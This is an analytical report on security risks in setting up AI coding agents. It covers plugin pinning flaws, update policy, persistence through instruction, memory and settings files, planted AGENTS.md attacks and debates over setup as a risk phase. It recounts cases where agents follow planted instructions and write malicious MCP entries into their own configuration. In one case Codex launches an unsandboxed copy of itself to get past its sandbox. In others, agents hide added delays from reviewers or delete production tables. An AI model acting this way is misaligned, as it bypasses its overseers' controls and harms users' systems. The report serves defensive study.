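| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
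| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no such change in the changelog on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch the product, which it is retiring for most users |

There appears to be no report of a Copilot fix. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's own documentation presents a pinned plugin as safe from later changes in the repository, which makes the lack of a reported fix awkward for the company. Until a fix arrives, Copilot users can reduce the risk by limiting who may add plugin sources and by finding out who controls the repositories their pinned plugins come from. People who still use Gemini CLI need to do the same or move to another agent.

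By 18 September, Plugin4Shell had no CVE number, the standard identifier that many companies use to track what they need to patch, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A security team that relied on either would have heard about the flaw from the news.

The finding is well supported, because two vendors changed their products in response and OpenAI's changelog names the missing check. AIR's claim that this is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept, since Check Point had published MCPoison a year earlier and AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. AIR's figure of millions of vulnerable agents measures exposure, not attacks.

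Even when an agent verifies a pinned hash, the hash identifies the code but not who put it there. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited this on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, to disguise malicious commits. GitHub Actions' new lockfiles don't verify where the pinned code came from.

### Whether to update automatically

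Automatic updates made the Plugin4Shell attack possible without a click, but they also delivered the fix. A developer whose copies of Claude Code and Codex updated automatically was safe before AIR published anything. Someone who read the release notes to decide whether to update Claude Code would have found nothing urgent. Similarly, Cursor's release notes for version 1.3 didn't mention MCPoison.

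Waiting before each update protects Nora if somebody exposes a malicious release during the wait, and harms her if an attacker exploits a flaw that the release would have fixed. Let m be the chance that a release is malicious, and c(d) the chance that somebody exposes it within d days. Let f be the chance that a release fixes a serious flaw, and x(d) the chance that an attacker uses that flaw against Nora within the same d days. If both outcomes are equally bad, a delay of d days helps when

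m × c(d) > f × x(d)

The following figures for a one-week delay are invented. One release in 2,000 is malicious, and somebody exposes 80% of those within the week. One release in 50 fixes a serious flaw, and the chance of an attack on Nora that week is 1%. The delay then avoids a risk of 0.0004 and adds one of 0.0002, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of an attack is 3%, the added risk rises to 0.0006 and she should update at once. Nobody has good figures for these quantities, but the inequality at least shows why one rule won't suit all software.

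The case for automatic updates is strong for a harness from a large vendor, because many people would notice a bad release and the vendor may fix serious flaws without announcing them. Some risk remains, since the altered extension in Cursor's marketplace also carried a trusted name. The case is weaker for ledger-sync. Tallis is one person with one account, so an attacker needs to compromise only that account, and few people would examine a new release. But a permanent pin is also risky, because if version 2.3 has a serious flaw, Nora will keep it until someone reviews 2.4 and moves the pin.

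A compromise would be to delay ordinary releases and let security fixes through immediately. This works only if publishers label their releases correctly. Anthropic and Cursor left the fixes for Plugin4Shell and MCPoison out of their release notes, so a filter based on release notes would have delayed both. An attacker could also label malware as an urgent security fix to get it through immediately.

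### Comparing the defences

A content hash is the most precise way to detect a change, provided that it covers the code that runs. A commit hash covers every file in the repository at that commit, including ledger-sync's start-up script if it is stored there, but not a package that the script downloads later. AIR's fake web-page skill showed this limit. The Next Web reports that the scanners checked the package AIR had submitted but not the linked content, which AIR could change afterwards. An approval tied to the package's exact content would have stayed valid after such a change. To prevent that, a harness would have to block such downloads or include them in the record.

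A hash also can't distinguish a good change from a bad one, so renewed consent leaves the user to decide what to do about version 2.4. A message that ledger-sync has changed, with "allow" and "cancel" buttons, would probably get little more attention than the prompts in Anthropic's experiment.

Showing developers the change itself would sometimes help. The malicious update to postmark-mcp added one line with an unfamiliar email address, which many developers would have questioned if they had seen it. Most updates are much longer, though, and some marketplaces don't show what changed. *Skill Issues* (2026), a summary of Orca Security's research on a prominent skills marketplace, notes that updates arrived with no changelog or list of differences. Orca's researchers showed that a skill could pass the marketplace's security audit and turn malicious in a later update.

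A harness could ask fewer questions by requesting approval again only when an update needs new privileges. This would catch a version of ledger-sync that needed access to Nora's login keys. It would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, which already had permission to send email and needed no new privileges to send an extra copy.

Delayed updates don't depend on the user's attention, but they only help if someone else finds the problem before the delay ends. The three-day cooldown that would have covered both malicious LiteLLM releases would have been too short for postmark-mcp. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of malicious software, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the release, so a two-week delay would have been long enough. No fixed delay would reliably have stopped a skill on skills.sh that behaved well until it had enough users, unless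 each update started a new waiting period and someone examined the update in that time.

In client-side verification, the agent itself compares what it has installed with what the reviewer approved. This takes little effort, needs no judgement from the user and would have stopped Plugin4Shell completely. But it only protects against changes made between review and installation. Malware will still pass the check if the reviewer missed it, or if no one reviewed the code and the pin just records the newest version on the day it was set.

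These defences work best together. For ledger-sync, Nora's team could pin a commit that covers the start-up script and the package, use an agent that verifies the pin, and wait a week or two before considering a new release. One person could then read the changes carefully and update the pin for everybody, which would replace a dozen hurried approvals. That person would also have to watch for security fixes, because if Tallis repaired a serious flaw while the reviewer was on holiday, the whole team would keep the vulnerable version until the reviewer came back.

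## How a compromise at setup persists

Suppose the reviewer on Nora's team discovers that an approved version of ledger-sync was malicious. Nora uninstalls it, and its tools disappear from her agent. But the server ran with her rights on the laptop, so it could have changed settings, written files or copied keys outside its own folder. Persistence means that an attacker's access or influence outlasts the session or software that introduced it.

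### Where an attacker's changes can remain

There are four main places to look:

- Operating-system startup items: entries that make a computer start a program whenever it boots or somebody logs in.
- Agent configuration: settings, hooks, permission rules and MCP server entries.
- Instruction and memory files: text that the harness loads as guidance, including notes the agent has written for later sessions.
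- Copied credentials: keys and tokens that the attacker already holds on another machine.

Nora's obvious responses are to end the session, uninstall the add-on and reinstall the agent. The table gives the likely effect of each, based on where harnesses normally store these things.

| Place | Ending the session | Uninstalling the add-on | Reinstalling the agent | What does remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
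| Startup items | No effect | Rarely helps, because the entry is separate from the add-on | No effect | Deleting the entry and the program it starts |
| Agent configuration | Clears only options chosen for that session | Removes the add-on's own entries, but not other settings it changed | Usually no effect | Correcting every affected settings file |
| Instruction and memory files | No effect | Removes only text stored inside the add-on | Usually no effect | Deleting the text and abandoning sessions that contain it |
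| Copied credentials | No effect | No effect | No effect | Revoking them at the service that issued them |

The altered Claude Code extension left startup scripts behind, so Cursor warned that uninstalling it might not be enough. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the scripts also stayed in place when users updated to Anthropic's next release.

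Reinstalling fails because it replaces the harness's program files but not Nora's settings and instruction files. Those stay in her home folder and her projects, and the new copy reads them again. Most people would want to keep their settings after a repair, but this means a clean copy of Claude Code can start with an attacker's configuration.

Even wiping the whole disk wouldn't affect copied credentials, although a short-lived token would at least expire.

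### Files that load at every session start

Malware authors have long used startup items because, with one entry in place, they don't have to break in again. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, argue that coding agents now have an equivalent in memory files and scheduled tasks. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, and the title refers to their view that whatever a model outputs runs with the user's full authority. They looked in today's agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found none for 65, most of them protections.

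An agent's configuration files resemble an operating system's startup items because a program reads each kind of record whenever it starts, without a new decision by the user. Software running under the user's account can often add to either. The main difference is that a startup item launches a program every time, while an instruction file only puts text in front of a model, which may not follow it. Hooks and local MCP servers are closer to startup items because the harness can start them without the model's involvement.

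Li and colleagues ran three agent harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in fresh containers without internet access. A script replaced the model and issued each harness's own tool calls, so the result did not depend on a model's judgement. The script wrote a note to a memory file in one session, and the researchers checked the model's input in the next. The note reappeared in all three harnesses. A note in the user-level memory file loaded in every project.

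Deleting the memory file did not remove every copy of the note, because the session's transcript already contained one. If Nora resumes that session, the harness loads the transcript again, including the note. None of the three harnesses checked where a transcript's contents came from. When the researchers added a forged record in the right format, each harness presented it to the model as a message from the user, in eight runs out of eight. After an attack, starting a new session is therefore safer than resuming an old one.

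In a related experiment, all three agents could write to their own settings files when permission prompts were bypassed, and Gemini CLI could also do so in its mode for automatic edits. Each of these combinations of agent and mode succeeded in all five runs. The researchers did not test whether the harness would then apply the changes.

These results identify a missing protection but don't measure an attack. The memory experiment shows that planted text reaches the model, but it doesn't show that the model follows it. Li and colleagues also judge that none of the weaknesses they found is an exploit by itself, because an attacker would need write access to the user's files. That is true of an outsider, but the agent already has write access, and an attacker can use it by manipulating the agent through a web page or document. A successful injection during an ordinary task can then change the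 setup, and the change will remain after the task ends.

### The file in a customer's Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports a near miss from that month. The firm's monitoring product stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package on a customer's computer, before any of the package's code ran. The agent was following an instruction in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where it was working. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

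The observed incident involved only one planted file and one blocked installation, with no known theft. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, adds that the file was aimed at Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It was 13 KB long, and its length and dull tone seem to have been part of the method, because agents refuse a short request to install the same package.

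Forever built a web page to show one way the file could have arrived. A site can save a file with any name and contents to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that nobody knows whether an attacker used this route against the customer. The download is also more noticeable than Forever suggests, because Chrome, Edge and Firefox show a notification even though they save the file without asking by default. Brave asked for approval when BleepingComputer tried the page.

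Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. That trust extends to any file added later. This is the same weakness as approving an MCP server by its name, except that the attacker doesn't need access to a shared repository. Codex did not check whether the instruction file existed when the user trusted the folder, or whether anyone had reviewed it since.

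An instruction file planted in Downloads may also affect an agent started in a subfolder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that Claude Code also looks for instruction files in the folders above the one where it starts. Since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. If Nora unpacked a sample project inside Downloads and opened it there, Claude Code could read a planted file from the folder above.

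Forever's telemetry suggests that many companies are exposed. The firm found agents running in the Downloads folder at roughly half of its customers, and around one agent session in four opened a web browser. The first figure seems to count companies, so one employee would be enough to put a large company in the exposed half. Forever also sells protection against this kind of attack, and its customers may not be typical. The figures are good evidence that people use agents in Downloads, but they don't show what share of developers do.

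### What happened in Forever's tests

Forever then ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the program the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Markovic reports that the researchers ran the real package only once.

Before installing the package, Codex added an MCP server entry to its own configuration for the whole computer. Every later Codex session would then run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. The experiments in *Ring-0 by Default* did not include this later step, in which the agent acts on the change it wrote. Blocking a malicious package may not be enough, because a security product could stop the installation and still leave behind an entry that triggers another attempt the next day.

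Codex's sandbox blocked network access during the test, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts off. David writes that the planted file contained the instruction to do this, while KIberblick quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote the option itself. Either way, nothing prevented a restricted agent from launching an unrestricted one, which made the sandbox much less useful.

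In a separate test on Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file, loosely based on the attacker's. Nobody has reported finding this file on a customer's machine. It called for a settings change that would send Claude Code's model requests, which carry the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. The file described that server as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. It normally asks for approval before such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong.

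The attack used two of the four places. The new address stayed in the folder's project settings, and the researchers had a token that worked elsewhere. KIberblick reports that they used the token against Anthropic's real service and received answers as that user. Their server could also send instructions to the agent in the next session. Running code within the same session was harder, succeeding in about a fifth of attempts. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of about half for code execution, but it seems to have combined the settings change with what the server could do afterwards.

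The two success rates are not a fair comparison of the products, because the files and their goals differed. However, Forever found Claude much harder to fool.

The Claude Code result also helps resolve the conflicting accounts of Anthropic's fix for CVE-2026-21852. Forever's redirect worked from a project's settings file, which suggests that the fix only delays such a change until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic may have changed the rule since the fix, but it isn't safe to assume that these changes are blocked completely.

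### Whether there was anything to patch

Forever concluded that there was "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as designed. Neither company appears to have responded publicly by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. Both companies already advise people to start agents in a project's own folder.

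Forever is right that no single bug explains the attack, but it is too lenient on the vendors. A harness could treat Downloads as untrusted however often someone works there. It could ask the user again whether to trust a folder when a new instruction file appears in it. Most usefully, it could refuse to let an agent add an MCP server or change the address for model requests unless a person approves that specific change. Few ordinary tasks require either change, so these prompts would be rare. Someone could still approve one carelessly, as people do with other prompts, but at present the defence depends largely on whether the model finds the instruction suspicious.

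In a related report, NVIDIA demonstrated that a compromised software library could detect that it was running under Codex and write a malicious AGENTS.md file, with instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of summaries for reviewers. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised library. The reply makes sense while the library is installed, because a malicious library can already run its own code. It is less convincing after a developer finds and removes the library, because the instruction file would remain and the agent would keep adding delays to new code.

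### Configuration files in the Miasma worm

Criminals have also put persistent changes into shared projects. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, from June 2026, analyses a worm called Miasma and counts 121 affected repositories. In one of them, a single change titled as a routine dependency update added six files. One unpacked a credential stealer, and the other five were configuration files for developer tools, meant to start the first.

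Across the campaign, the attackers used seven kinds of configuration file, covering Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. Depending on the tool, the stealer could start when a developer installed dependencies, ran tests, opened the folder or began an agent session. Most of the tools that can launch it when a folder is opened or a session begins first show a one-time trust prompt, which SafeDep says developers click through without reading. The stealer searched for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploaded them to public repositories the attackers had created.

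The malware was harder to remove because it could start from several tools. A developer who deleted the Claude Code hook could still start the stealer by opening the same folder in VS Code. Deleting the whole folder would not help for long either, because a fresh copy of the shared repository would bring the files back until somebody removed them from the repository itself. The count of 121 covers repositories, so it doesn't show how many developers opened one or lost credentials.

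CoderLegion's *i handed claude code the keys*, a community post about a worm from 2026, describes the same problem from a user's side. Even if a developer removed the poisoned package and cleared the package manager's cache, the hooks would still be on disk, ready to run in the next session.

Configuration files can also escape malware scanners. Google Cloud describes a malicious editor configuration file stored in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. The file was meant to download and run code when someone opened the folder. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that it was malicious, and Google's threat intelligence service linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. But security engines failed to flag the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal. A plausible reason is that it contained no malware itself, only an instruction to download some.

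### How many sessions a lasting change affects

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Nora starts five agent sessions a day, and an attacker has added a malicious entry to her user-level configuration, which every session loads. If she finds it after 30 days, it has affected

5 × 30 = 150 sessions

An injection confined to one session affects one.

The difference matters even when each session is unlikely to go wrong. Suppose the entry has a 2% chance of causing harm in any given session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of harm at least once in the month is

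1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

compared with 2% for the single injection. Independence is a generous assumption for an instruction file. A model that ignores a planted instruction on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday too, so the true figure could be much lower. It is more reasonable for an entry whose effect depends on what Nora happens to be doing, such as one that waits for her to open a customer's records.

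The count weights all sessions equally, though they are rarely equally harmful. If the attacker copies Nora's keys in the first session, the other 149 may add very little harm. One injected session that deletes a production database would be far worse than 150 that each add a short delay. The count also leaves out harm done with stolen credentials outside these sessions, since the attacker can use them while Nora's laptop is switched off.

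The example may also misstate the number of sessions. A change to one project's settings affects only Nora's work on that project, but if she commits it to the shared repository, it can reach her colleagues. With ten people working at the same rate, the total would be 1,500 sessions. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page, however, might reach thousands of separate sessions without changing anyone's setup. The example doesn't show how often either kind of attack occurs, and the 30 days are invented too.

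The comparison also assumes that the injection stays confined to one session. An injection that causes the agent to write a memory file or a settings entry starts in one session but can affect later ones, so it belongs with the 150.

### Recovering from a compromise

Recovery has to deal with all four places, and the order of the steps matters. The first step is to disconnect the machine from the network and stop the agent, which prevents scripts that are still running from sending more data or receiving new commands. Anyone who has already copied a key can still use it, so the next urgent step is to revoke it from a different computer.

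Nora should use that clean machine to revoke every credential that the affected laptop could reach, starting with those that can do the most damage. If she replaced them from the laptop, the attacker might get the new ones too. For the same reason, she shouldn't put any replacements on the laptop until she has cleaned or rebuilt it. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* warns that new tokens alone may not end an attack if a malicious hook keeps rewriting the MCP configuration, because the hook would redirect the agent again and the attacker would collect the new token.

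Nora should check more of the laptop than the add-on that raised the alarm. She should start with user-level settings and instruction files, because they load in every project, and then check project settings, MCP server entries, hooks, scheduled tasks, startup items and the list of keys allowed to log in remotely. She should also look for instruction files in folders where she doesn't expect any, including Downloads. A copy of her configuration saved before the attack would make this much easier, since she could compare it with the current one instead of trying to remember what she had approved.

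She shouldn't ask the affected agent to do the inspection, because it would load the same configuration and instruction files she is trying to check. Its transcript is useful but not conclusive, because Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when permission prompts were bypassed. Logs held elsewhere, such as the issue tracker's record of requests, are better evidence because software on the laptop can't edit them.

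If the only change was one settings entry and no unknown program ran, correcting the entry and replacing the credentials may be enough. Once malware has run, it is hard to be sure an inspection has found everything. Forever advises treating a computer as compromised if the package from the Downloads case is installed on it. Rebuilding means erasing the machine and reinstalling the operating system and software from trusted sources. This might take Nora a working day, which is worth spending if the laptop holds keys to customers' invoices.

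A rebuild can still fail if it restores too much. A full backup from last week may contain the malicious settings, and a fresh copy of an infected repository will. It is safer to restore documents and reviewed source code, then set up the agent again by hand. Before anyone opens the shared project, somebody should remove the malicious files from the repository and warn colleagues who may already have copied them.

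## Whether setup is a distinct risk phase

When one session goes wrong, Nora can often stop it and redo an afternoon's work. After the malicious server, she had to go back over months of decisions and perhaps rebuild her laptop. Contrasts like this have led some researchers to treat setup as a risk phase of its own. The argument has four premises:

1. Setup grants authority that later sessions inherit.
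2. Safeguards that watch an agent at work often don't cover setup.
3. A compromise at setup tends to last.
4. Some controls work only before installation.

Setup therefore needs its own threat model (an account of who might attack and how), controls and measurements.

Each premise describes a tendency, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. In most of the serious objections, the critic accepts a premise but argues that it doesn't make setup a distinct risk phase, because the same thing happens at runtime or because an older field already deals with it.

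### Lasting authority and "always allow"

A person may install a skill once and run it in many later sessions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of research on open agents, separates deployment from operation for this reason.

In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) of Bluebear Security go further and propose that companies track an agent's standing combination of tools, credentials and approval settings as a vulnerability, even when no product has a bug. In their example, three developers had turned off approval for individual commands on machines that also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted temporary tables from production systems. The developers meant to rebuild these tables, so no harm followed, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting important ones. The records are confidential,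 so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The developers had turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work. Nora can likewise create a lasting permission by clicking "always allow" halfway through a task. If runtime choices also last, lasting authority can't be what makes setup a distinct risk phase.

One could consistently count such a click as setup, but that makes the first premise true almost by definition. More usefully, the harness can recognise these moments. Claude Code already saves only permanent approvals as rules, so it could treat those approvals more strictly.

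Some permissions that come with an installation are brief. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scanning the Harness* that a Claude Code skill can approve tools in advance, but only until the user's next message. But the approval is written in the skill's file, so it takes effect again whenever the skill runs.

The danger in the database example came from combining production access with disabled approvals, and checking either decision alone could have missed it. Turning off approvals may be reasonable on a machine with no valuable credentials, and production access may be reasonable when a person approves each command.

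### Runtime safeguards and the software supply chain

A package can run code during installation, and a project can start a server, without the model requesting either action. A safeguard that reviews only the model's requests will miss both.

Researchers have also paid more attention to runtime than to setup, though this doesn't show which phase is more dangerous. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine earlier safety benchmarks for agents. All nine test runtime, but only one tests configuration and only one tests the installation of extensions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one paper in its category for the packaging of skills and plugins.

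A sceptic could argue that setup already belongs to software supply-chain security, which checks the outside code a project depends on. That field has used signatures, pinned dependencies and scanners for years. The install gap that Bagmar and Saraf describe also predates AI agents.

This objection is strong for downloaded code but covers only part of what Nora did. Supply-chain checks apply to her harness, MCP server and plugin. They help much less with her permission mode, her decision to trust a folder, or an API key that can delete every ticket.

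Kapner and colleagues' scan of 2,660 public GitHub repositories containing agent setups gives a rough measure of the difference. It found a security exposure in 409 (15.4%). In 260, a server entry named a package without fixing its version, which is a standard supply-chain weakness. The other 149 had only overly broad permissions, such as unrestricted shell access, which a check on package versions would have missed. The sample over-represents projects that advertise their agent tools, and the scan did not measure whether these settings led to harm.

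Kapner and colleagues still regard configuration review as part of supply-chain security. If that term covers permissions and credentials as well as code, the objection succeeds, but supply-chain security then has to take on new work. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), for example, describes an MCP server as "not merely an installed package", because its tool names and descriptions also influence what the agent plans. An ordinary bill of materials, which lists components and versions, doesn't record this influence.

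### Poisoned memory

There is good evidence for the third premise, since a malicious server can leave behind startup items and altered settings, and can steal keys. But a lasting compromise can also begin without any setup. The Frontier Model Forum warns that once false information enters an agent's memory, the agent can keep acting on it long after the source is gone. An agent might read a poisoned web page in March, save a note from it and act on that note in June, without any change to its code, permissions or credentials.

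A malicious hook is more reliable for the attacker than a planted note, which the model may ignore, but it doesn't necessarily last longer.

Bai and colleagues found that attacks left a lasting change in 4.0% to 23.9% of runs and achieved their aim in 12.6% to 80.9%, depending on the model and harness. The published figures don't divide the lasting changes by phase, so they can't show whether attacks on configuration persist more than other attacks. Persistence is a good reason to protect everything that carries over between sessions, including memory, so it is a weak reason to single out setup.

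### Installation in the middle of a task

The fourth premise is clearest for malware that steals credentials during installation, because any later warning comes too late. Checks before installation can also find many problems. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses a language model to read an entire skill without running it. The scanner found the planted attack in all 345 controlled tests. It also flagged 17.6% of 954 popular skills from the skills.sh registry, mostly for latent weaknesses that a careless developer might introduce.

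Agents make it harder to say what "before installation" means. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes tools, servers and skills that agents can discover, install and configure while they run. If an agent installs a package halfway through a task, the installation is part of runtime, and a boundary between setup and runtime looks artificial.

Setup can still count as a distinct risk phase if the control is tied to setup events rather than to a date. Bagmar and Saraf's hook examines an installation command before it runs, whether the agent issues it on the first day or in the middle of a task. But this defense gives up part of the original claim, because a phase normally ends, and an agent that keeps installing things never leaves setup for good. It would be more accurate to call setup a class of events.

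Checks before installation also miss some risks. Mecca and colleagues examine a fixed copy of each skill, so they exclude later changes to content hosted elsewhere. Li and colleagues point out that somebody may also modify the skill itself after installation. These risks are reasons to add later checks, but they don't make the earlier ones unnecessary.

### The case for a separate phase

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) makes the fullest case for a separate phase. It treats every skill as untrusted code until somebody has verified it. Each skill carries a signed list of the actions it may take and one of four verification levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. At start-up, the harness checks the signature, the signer's authority to vouch for the skill, and the claimed level. It then freezes the set of skills for the session, so adding another requires restarting the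 process.

The best argument for this design is that the harness makes its decisions before the agent reads any outside content, so an attacker can't use a poisoned web page to influence them. Verification also reduces later prompts, because a verified skill requires approval only for actions outside its list, while an unverified one requires it for every action that can't be undone. Since people approve most prompts without much thought, a careful review at setup may well protect them better than many prompts afterwards.

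Metere has a working implementation but only outlines a test of how well the verification works. He describes the formal level as aspirational. The restart would also be a nuisance for people whose agents often need new skills.

Other papers support the same view in less detail. *AgentWard* (2026) makes initialization the first of five stages because a malicious plugin or excessive permissions can compromise an agent before it has a task. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses stages to show which controls can still take effect in time. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) makes the strongest claim, calling creation and configuration the most important phase for security. It bases this ranking on judged likelihood multiplied by judged impact, so the ranking is expert opinion rather than a measurement.

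### The case for supply-chain security

The supply-chain view has a practical advantage because companies already have tools, staff and procedures for supply-chain risk. Bhardwaj adapts an existing scheme of four trust levels to skills and lists each skill's components in a standard format that compliance departments already use. Kapner and colleagues recommend familiar steps such as pinning versions and reviewing permissions before sharing a configuration.

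Aman Sharma, Frank Reyes and Martin Monperrus take the same approach in *YUL*, applying an old practice inside a harness. They gave agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any package. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of usable runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. The researchers then added a check that blocked outdated versions and named the newest release. When an agent first chose an outdated version, it ended on the newest one in 93% of runs for Opus and 96% for DeepSeek. The check worked during ordinary tasks, with no separate setup phase.

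An outdated version can be safer than the newest one, though. While the malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI in March, a rule requiring the newest version would presumably have rejected the safe version in favor of a malicious one. The supply-chain view is also weak when the software is genuine but has too much access, as in the database example.

### The case for continuous verification

A third group of researchers would not rely on any earlier approval. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the record of an approval with the facts at the moment the agent acts. For example, an agent may still have permission to issue policies after the facts behind one particular policy have changed, and an ordinary permission check would let it issue that policy.

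*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) combines trust, stability and risk into a score that determines how much an agent may do. The agent's authority rises only after several good readings in a row but falls immediately after a sharp drop.

This approach suits agents that change constantly. The same check would apply to the agent's next action whether a new danger came from an update, a planted memory or a package installed halfway through a task. However, a script or hook can act without going through the checker, so the check has to cover installations too.

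Continuous verification also needs a trustworthy setup. The evaluation in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the identities, evidence and enforcement it depends on are protected. If an attacker had configured them, more frequent checks would only repeat the same wrong result. Continuous verification can therefore reduce reliance on setup decisions, but it can't remove setup as a source of risk.

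### Five hard cases

Five cases test the definition of setup as any change to an agent's code, permissions or credentials.

An automatic update counts as setup even though nobody makes a decision when it runs. Unit 42 warns that people who keep their tools current can receive a malicious MCP server without noticing. The definition covers this case, but controls that rely on asking the user work poorly here because the user may not be there to answer.

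For **a cloned project that carries settings**, it is harder to say when setup happens. Copying the files does not set anything up. Setup happens when the harness applies the settings, which should be after the user trusts the folder. The settings may also leave the exact code to be chosen later. Kapner and colleagues found an unpinned server package in 24.5% of the setups that had MCP configuration, so two people who clone one of these projects a month apart may run different code.

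Setup and runtime overlap when an agent adds a server to its own configuration, as happened in the Downloads-folder attack. A harness that applied only its ordinary runtime rules would not account for the change's lasting effect. Metere proposes requiring a person's approval when an agent modifies a skill, and verifying the new version before the next session. The same rule would make sense for servers.

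**A cloud agent rebuilt for every task** loses any changes made on its temporary machine, which seems to weaken the first and third premises. But the instructions for building the machine persist, as do the project's shared settings and any credentials the service supplies. An attacker who changes the build instructions can affect every later task. Any rebuild could be a new setup event if the instructions fetch the newest software versions, but not if they pin every version, because the rebuild then repeats earlier decisions.

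**A setup managed by an administrator** best fits the idea of a separate phase, because an identifiable person makes the decisions before anyone uses the agent. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted tools, with a sandbox for testing anything else before it gets real data. However, Nora may still add permissions of her own, so setup is finished only for the settings she can't change. A mistake by the administrator would also affect every user at once.

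The table shows what each view's principles imply for these cases. Most entries are inferences, not proposals researchers have made for that exact case.

| Case | Separate phase | Supply-chain security | Continuous verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic update | Verify the new version before the next session | Check its source, signature and contents | Check what the new version tries to do |
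| Cloned project | Apply nothing until someone has reviewed the settings | Pin the servers and scan the settings | Compare each action with current permissions |
| Agent adds a server | Require approval and a restart | Check the server package | Reduce the agent's authority if the change looks risky |
| Cloud agent rebuilt per task | Verify the recipe and each change to it | Pin all the software in the recipe | Issue credentials for one task at a time |
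| Managed setup | Let only the administrator loosen the rules | Keep a list of approved suppliers | Recheck the user and the task as they change |

### Findings that would decide between the views

Incident counts by phase would be the most direct evidence, but nobody appears to have published them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closest, sorting 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 by setting and cause. The supply chain of MCP servers, skills and extensions accounts for 28, or 14%. Another 67 involve coding agents, and some of those may also have begun with a setup decision.

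Of the 72 incidents that happened in the wild, 62 had no attacker. The other ten are too few to compare phases. The 62 incidents without an attacker also suggest that a threat model for setup should include honest mistakes, such as giving a benign agent access to a production database.

Larger collections don't fill the gap. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) classifies 6,639 incidents by type of risk, not by phase. Some lists also mix demonstrations with real harm. *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes CVE-2025-59536 among production incidents, although Check Point's account of that flaw describes a demonstration and mentions no victims.

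Almost every action an agent takes uses authority that somebody granted at setup, so relabelling these incidents by phase on that basis would make setup look responsible for nearly everything. It would be better to attribute an incident to setup only if a reasonable check at that stage would have prevented it without blocking the agent's legitimate work.

Bai and colleagues ran the only experiment that compares phases. They wrote 128 test cases across six phases, each combining an ordinary request with a hidden attack. Four models ran in all three harnesses, and configuration had the highest average attack success in every harness. In one case, the agent had to set up a search index using a file that also called for a secret token in plain text and access for the whole workspace. The user had asked for a configuration change, so the unsafe values looked like part of the job.

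If all six phases were equally risky and the three harnesses gave independent results, the chance of one phase coming first in all three would be

6 × (1/6)³ = 1/36 ≈ 3%

But the results were not independent, because every harness ran the same cases with the same models. If the 22 configuration cases were easier to exploit, they would probably rank first in every harness. Bai and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. They also gave each phase about the same number of cases, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often attacks occur in practice. It is reasonable evidence that agents are bad at spotting unsafe settings within an authorised change, but not that configuration is the most dangerous phase overall.

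A human comparison group would help separate the risk of installing software from the risk of letting an agent do it. Bagmar and Saraf did not include one, and the partial evidence is mixed. They cite an older experiment in which packages with lookalike names were installed 45,334 times in two weeks. The agents they tested caught most such names, which may mean agents notice them better than people do, but the older experiment doesn't show how many people avoided the mistake. Singla and colleagues found that agents chose vulnerable versions more often than people did, though the two groups may have been doing different work.

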